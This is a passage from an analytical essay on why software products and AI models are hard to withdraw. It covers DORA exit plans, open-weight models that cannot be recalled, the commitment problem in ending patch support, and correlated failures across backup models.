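Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. As enacted, it does not require developers to be able to shut down a model.

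Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to have a documented exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan how they would move the work and test the plan sufficiently, so that they can leave a supplier without interrupting their business or harming their customers. The requirement would almost certainly cover a hosted AI model that screens payments.

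DORA also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, in which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere. This is reasonable when a contract ends, but would help little if the provider had to shut down a dangerous model for everybody. The bank would then need the separate plans for sudden outages that DORA requires, because a plan to move to another model over six months may leave it with nothing to use the next day.

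Even so, if a provider's banking customers have exit plans with a tested alternative, the provider can shut down the model with less fear of the consequences. DORA does not cover hospitals or ordinary software companies, so many of the model's other customers may not be ready to lose it.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

O'Brien and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable for them. The Commission could ask the developer to remove the download page, but existing copies would keep working. The definition of a full shutdown in California's vetoed bill reflected this limit, covering only the copies that a developer controlled.

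In November 2026 the chairmen of the US House committees on homeland security and the Chinese Communist Party warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

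In the foreword, the chairmen write that replacing the AI models "can take months of work", which is close to the time the Pentagon needed. Their warning of several years and billions in costs to taxpayers is about embedded foreign technology in general, but Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported it as a forecast for removing the models.

The chairmen are more worried about finding the models. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside a product to customers who may not know where the model came from. An inspector can't look for it as one would look for equipment on a mast. If finding every copy is the slow part, "years" may be realistic for the whole economy even though one company could switch in months. The report recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would make copies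 easier to find. The chairmen want to promote American models, so they have a reason to stress the danger of Chinese ones, but copies of an open-weight model from any country would be just as hard to trace.

A list of components would not reach people who use a model to do harm, and a recall notice would not persuade them to delete it. The chairmen write that anyone can strip the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

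Cloud companies could enforce a partial withdrawal. Most large-scale use of AI, including open-weight models, runs on their computers, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could identify who is running a harmful model and shut it down. The police would need a quick way to contact the companies. A cloud shutdown might stop a service with a million users, but a hospital or a criminal with suitable hardware could keep running the model.

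The hospital has a good reason to choose open weights, because the developer cannot turn off a copy on the hospital's own computers, even if it retires the model or the two have a dispute. The chairmen themselves report that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such changes might keep an American company from getting the next version, but they would not disable the one it already had.

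The hospital would have to pay for the hardware, find staff to maintain the model, and take responsibility for any flaws. If the developer released a corrected version, the hospital would have to test and install it, and some hospitals would be slow to do so, as some were with Windows patches before WannaCry.

A hospital could instead use a hosted model for daily work and keep an open-weight one as its fallback. The provider could then shut down the hosted model in an emergency, and the hospital would still have a model to use. Like the Pentagon, the hospital would have to test its backup regularly, and it would also have to check whether the backup has the same flaw. A trick that makes one model give dangerous answers may work on another, so the hospital might switch to a model that is also dangerous and that nobody can withdraw.

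## What makes a product hard to withdraw

Of the products in the table below, only Flash Player and the older AI models sold through APIs mostly went away when planned. The others got extra patches, a later deadline or a reprieve, or never had a deadline.

| Product | Who controlled the running copy | Who wanted it gone | Substitute | Notice | Who bore the harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
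| Windows XP | Users | Microsoft | Windows 7 or 8.1 | About 1,000 days | Owners of unpatched machines and others on their networks | Support ended in 2014, with free patches as late as 2019 |
| Windows 10 at home | Users | Microsoft | Windows 11, often on a new PC | Years | Users without patches, and people who bought a PC to beat the deadline | Microsoft moved the last updates to 2026, then 2027 |
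| Flash Player | Users, until a built-in date check | Adobe and browser makers | Open web standards | Over three years, but 33 days for the exact date of the block | Organisations with old Flash tools | The block began on time |
| COBOL benefit systems | State governments | The same governments | None until a state built one | No deadline | People waiting for benefits | 28 states still used them in 2020 |
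| Lloyds' platform at TSB | Lloyds | TSB and its owner, Sabadell | Sabadell's platform | TSB set its own date | Bank customers | TSB left in one weekend, and the new platform failed |
| Older AI models sold through APIs | Provider | Provider | Newer models | Usually two to six months | Developers who had not migrated | Most shutdowns went ahead, and most migrations in public code came late |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-5 and its successors | None in 2025, 15 days in 2026 | Users attached to it, and vulnerable users while it stayed | OpenAI restored it within days and removed it six months later |
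| Claude at the Pentagon | The Pentagon and Palantir | The Pentagon | ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini | Six months | Anthropic and military staff | The Pentagon removed it in about seven months |

The availability of a good substitute seems to matter more than the vendor's control over running copies. OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o at any time but still brought it back, while Adobe got rid of most of Flash on schedule even though the program ran on other people's computers. Few people needed Flash by 2021, and most buyers leave an old AI model before its provider retires it. GPT-5, however, was partly broken on the day it replaced GPT-4o.

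A substitute can also be good for most users and nearly useless to some. *Ending the Life of a Software Product* points out that a large organisation can easily have more than 10,000 applications, many of which work on only one version of Windows. Windows 7 was therefore a poor substitute for XP in organisations that relied on programs that ran only on XP.

Long notice did little by itself. XP's users had almost three years' warning and many still missed the deadline, while OpenAI's second removal of GPT-4o succeeded with 15 days' notice. But eight cases are too few to settle much. Most of these are well known because something went wrong, so the table probably makes withdrawal look harder than it usually is.

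### The promise not to rescue anyone

Microsoft told XP users to expect no more free patches, then released one 23 days after support ended. It had good reasons for both. Before an attack, a vendor benefits if users believe they will get no more free patches, because more of them will pay to migrate. Once an attack is spreading, withholding a patch can't change users' earlier decision not to migrate, while releasing one for free prevents damage and bad publicity. Users who expect this have little reason to believe the original announcement.

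Economists call this a commitment problem. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there. If everybody knew the government would never pay for dams and levees, sensible people would live elsewhere. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the expense. So they build, and the government protects them. A law against building there would have prevented both the construction and the expense of protecting it.

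At each point, the government in this example takes the best action available, considering all the later consequences. But it mistakenly treats the houses as given, even though people built them because they expected the dams. Kydland and Prescott show that deciding later does no harm only if people's expectations don't affect what they do beforehand, or if what they do beforehand doesn't affect the result.

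*Drawing a Line in the Sand* (Ghoshal, Lahiri and Dey, 2017) applies this reasoning to a vendor that wants to stop patching an old product. Announcing the end of support increases demand for the new version, so the vendor raises its price. The higher price leads many customers to keep the old version. With so many of them exposed, the vendor decides that stopping is too risky and goes back on its announcement.

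In this model, the commitment problem reduces the vendor's profit, but the profit can rise when extending support becomes more expensive. This is probably because customers are then more likely to believe that the vendor will refuse. If so, Microsoft made its deadlines for XP and Windows 10 less credible by selling extended support, because it then had patches ready to give away. Adobe made extending support harder by building in a block that it could not cancel remotely.

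### What the hope of a rescue is worth

Suppose a freight company runs an unsupported system, and migrating would cost it $200,000 a year. If it keeps the system, it has a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs $3 million. That is an expected loss of $300,000 a year, which is more than the cost of migrating, so the company should migrate.

Now suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor would release a free patch during an attack, and that the patch would avert 80% of the loss. Its expected loss is then:

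$300,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = $180,000

Staying with the old product is now $20,000 a year cheaper than migrating, so the company stays. The vendor has promised nothing, and the company may never get a patch.

The result depends heavily on how much a late patch can save.

| What the company expects | Yearly cost of staying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $300,000 | Migrate |
| 50% chance of a patch that averts 80% | $180,000 | Stay |
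| 50% chance of a patch that averts 30% | $255,000 | Migrate |
| Certain rescue that averts 30% | $210,000 | Migrate |

If the chance of a rescue is 50%, staying makes sense only if the patch would avert more than two thirds of the loss. A patch released in the middle of an attack is unlikely to avert that much. WannaCry had already disabled hospitals when Microsoft released the XP patch, and the kill switch, not the patch, stopped most of the damage.

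Many users don't install a patch even when one is available. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, point out that the NotPetya attack spread through the same flaw as WannaCry a month later, despite the publicity. NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk to halt work at 76 port terminals and cost it between $200 million and $300 million. Two weeks after Microsoft patched the BlueKeep flaw in 2019, nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable, according to Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019). Microsoft released that patch before any known attack, so it could have prevented almost all the losses for anyone who installed it promptly.

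A 50% chance of a rescue is also probably too high. *Microsoft's decision to patch Windows XP is a mistake* (2014), an essay in Ars Technica, notes that Internet Explorer had needed security fixes in 11 of the previous 12 months. Microsoft made an exception for one flaw that had been in the news, but XP users could expect no patch for most of the others. The company in the example should therefore average its chance of a rescue over every kind of attack, including those that get no news coverage.

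People may not make this calculation, though. The essay's main complaint is that the free patch vindicated managers who had bet that Microsoft "would blink", and embarrassed the IT staff who had asked them for money to migrate. Schneier's *Is Continuing to Patch Windows XP a Mistake?* quotes the essay at length but calls the decision a hard trade-off. That seems fairer, because an unpatched machine can harm people besides its owner, and the essay gives them little weight.

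### Other people's losses

In August and colleagues' model, an unpatched user's chance of being hit by a spreading attack is the chance that the attack appears, multiplied by the share of users who are unpatched. If an attack is certain and 20% of users are unpatched, each of them has a 20% chance of being hit. If half of them install a free patch, the risk to the other half falls to 10%, although they have done nothing.

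Harm to others also changes the freight company's case. Suppose an attack on it would cost its customers and suppliers another $1 million, or $100,000 a year on average. The chance of a rescue patch reduces that to $60,000. The company considers only its own cost of $180,000 and stays, but the total cost is $240,000, which is $40,000 more than migrating. If nobody else were harmed and the patch cost the vendor nothing, staying would be cheaper overall, though the vendor would lose a sale.

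If everyone believed the refusal, it would therefore save $40,000 a year for each company it persuaded to migrate. Some users, such as a hospital with a scanner that only the supplier can update, can't migrate at any reasonable price. They would stay anyway, and if their losses matched the freight company's, the refusal would raise each one's total cost from $240,000 to $400,000. On these invented figures, a refusal is worthwhile only if more than four users migrate for every one that can't.

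That ratio probably gets worse as a product ages, because the users who can leave easily do so first. By 2017 England's health service had moved most of its devices off XP, and refusing a patch would have persuaded few of the remaining owners to switch. The stronger argument for refusing was that people with newer versions of Windows were learning whether Microsoft keeps to its deadlines for ending support.

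*Let the Pirates Patch?* (August and Tunca, 2008) examines a similar choice, whether a vendor should let people with pirated copies install security patches. Withholding patches makes pirated copies less attractive, which may lead some people to buy the program, but unpatched copies also put paying customers at risk. In the model, the vendor earns most by giving patches to everybody if installing them is cheap enough. It earns more by withholding them when many people are inclined to pirate, or when attacks are a serious risk and enforcement against piracy is weak.

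August and Tunca find that a vendor may withhold patches from pirated copies instead of investing in security, which can greatly reduce the overall benefit to society. Withholding patches can be best for society when anti-piracy enforcement is strong, but free patching can be best when it is weak. Withholding can also increase piracy. According to *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, a vendor may raise its price because the gap between legal and pirated copies has widened, and end up with more pirates than if the patch had been free.

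As with pirates, Microsoft earned nothing from patching XP users' machines in 2017 and wanted to sell them something newer. But XP users had paid for their copies, and some could not move to a newer system. Under these models, Microsoft therefore had less reason to withhold a patch from XP users than from pirates.

A vendor can commit in advance to fixing some problems in a retired product and not others. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat rule, such as no flood relief under any circumstances, from a rule that sets different responses to different circumstances in advance. Microsoft could announce that it will patch retired products only against flaws that a worm could use to spread. This would protect people other than the products' owners, and the owners would know not to expect patches for other flaws. The XP patches of May 2017 and May 2019 would have fit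 this rule, but the browser patch of 2014 would not.

### Depending on a version, a provider or AI itself

A customer can depend on one model version, on the company that provides it, or on having some AI model to do the work. Replacing versions rapidly mainly weakens dependence on any one version.

Even a dominant version can lose its position quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace in early 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, while rivals also released comparable models. Its price had not changed. Zhang and colleagues found that versions generally lose share inside each application that uses them, so developers are replacing one model with another. They switch more slowly in some fields. A leading version's share of health-related use took about 38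 weeks to halve, roughly four times as long as in programming.

Businesses change AI providers less readily than they upgrade models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a business may stay with its provider even when a rival's model is just as capable, because switching would require it to adapt its prompts and workflows again.

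A provider can still lose its lead while most of its customers stay. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27%, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Businesses mostly added providers instead of replacing them, so much of the change must have come from new spending, and old applications may have stayed with their original providers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) similarly argues that even in a market with many providers, a particular customer may depend on one because of its tools and data.

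Other evidence suggests that dependence on a provider is fairly weak. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active chatbot users had used at least two models, though the sample was unusually comfortable with technology. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, whose weights are not public, processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories processed 23%, although the amount of text they processed had grown. OpenRouter's customers can switch most easily, so a provider is less likely to lose a customer such as a hospital.

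Replacing models quickly doesn't reduce dependence on AI in general, and may increase it. When a bank moves its fraud checks to a better model, it stops depending on the old version but still needs a model for them. It may also give the new model work that the old one couldn't do. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026. Some of that growth came from OpenRouter becoming more popular, but developers plainly weren't using AI less, even though each version lasted only months.

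### A flaw in every substitute

The hardest model to withdraw would be one whose substitutes all had the same dangerous flaw. If its provider shut it down, customers would move to a rival's model and still be exposed to the flaw, and if every provider shut down its model at once, they would have no replacement. The BlueKeep flaw was easier to escape because Windows 8 and 10 didn't have it.

Suppose a hospital's main model and its backup each have a 1% chance of developing a dangerous flaw in a given year. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both models develop one in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If half the flaws in the main model also affect the backup, the chance is about 1 in 200. The backup is still worth having, but it is far less reliable than the hospital might assume from having two suppliers.

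Earlier studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. Tieman and Markou looked for a way to find models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, since two texts compress into a smaller file when they share a lot of structure.

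The pairs whose answers had less in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, after allowing for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers. The relationship was modest, averaging about −0.22, where −1 would be perfect. Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose teams of five models that voted on each answer. These teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams. A hospital could use such a method to choose a better backup model, but the backup would still share many of the main model's errors.

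*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more dramatic result, but it is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who sensibly said 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

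*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises this objection more generally. Whether models seem to agree "too much" depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. The studies also measured wrong answers, not dangerous behaviour. Even if models fail the same trick questions, that doesn't prove that one trick will get past every model's safeguards. But a buyer shouldn't assume that a backup model is safe just because another company made it.

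### Where AI models differ from old software

Hosted AI models are in some ways much easier to withdraw than Windows XP was, because the provider controls every copy. August and colleagues propose charging software users for the right to decide whether to install patches, with a discount for those who accept them automatically. Customers of a hosted model usually can't keep an unpatched copy, even by paying for it.

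Products are also easier to withdraw when people replace them often. Schneier argues that computers and phones are fairly secure partly because people replace them every few years, while a refrigerator may last 25 years. Hosted models are replaced faster than phones, but an open-weight model built into a machine could stay in use as long as the machine does.

The commitment problem takes another form when a provider hosts the model. Before a crisis, the provider gains by saying that it would shut down a dangerous model at once. In a crisis, the shutdown would hurt customers who have no fallback, so the provider may hesitate or exempt them. Customers who expect this have less reason to pay for a fallback, much like the people who built on the flood plain. Without fallbacks, a shutdown does more harm, which gives the provider more reason to hesitate.

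The earlier figures show how this might happen. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost it $3 million, and a tested fallback costs $200,000 a year. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, so the fallback is worth buying. If the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider would exempt it, the expected loss falls to $150,000 and the bank won't buy the fallback. EU law requires banks to have a fallback for critical services, and such a rule works like the ban on building.

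In other ways, losing a hosted model is worse than losing old software. The railway depot in Dalian could go back to an old copy of Flash, but a customer of a hosted model has no copy to run. If the replacement fails, only the provider can bring back the old model, and the provider may have withdrawn that model because it was dangerous.

People may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. When some Pentagon staff lost Claude, they could go back to Excel, though it was slow, because they still knew how. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each read 50 letters a day. It gives the work to an AI model, keeps ten clerks for difficult cases and grows until it receives 8,000 letters a day. If the model stops, the ten clerks can read only 500. The other 7,500 pile up every day while the insurer looks for people to hire, and the ten clerks who could train them are busy reading letters. Wisconsin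 had a similar problem in 2020, when it had to add adjudicators during the surge in unemployment claims.

The insurer could keep more clerks and have them read a share of the letters every week to stay in practice. But the model could do this work more cheaply, and after a few years without a shutdown, somebody would probably suggest cutting the expense.
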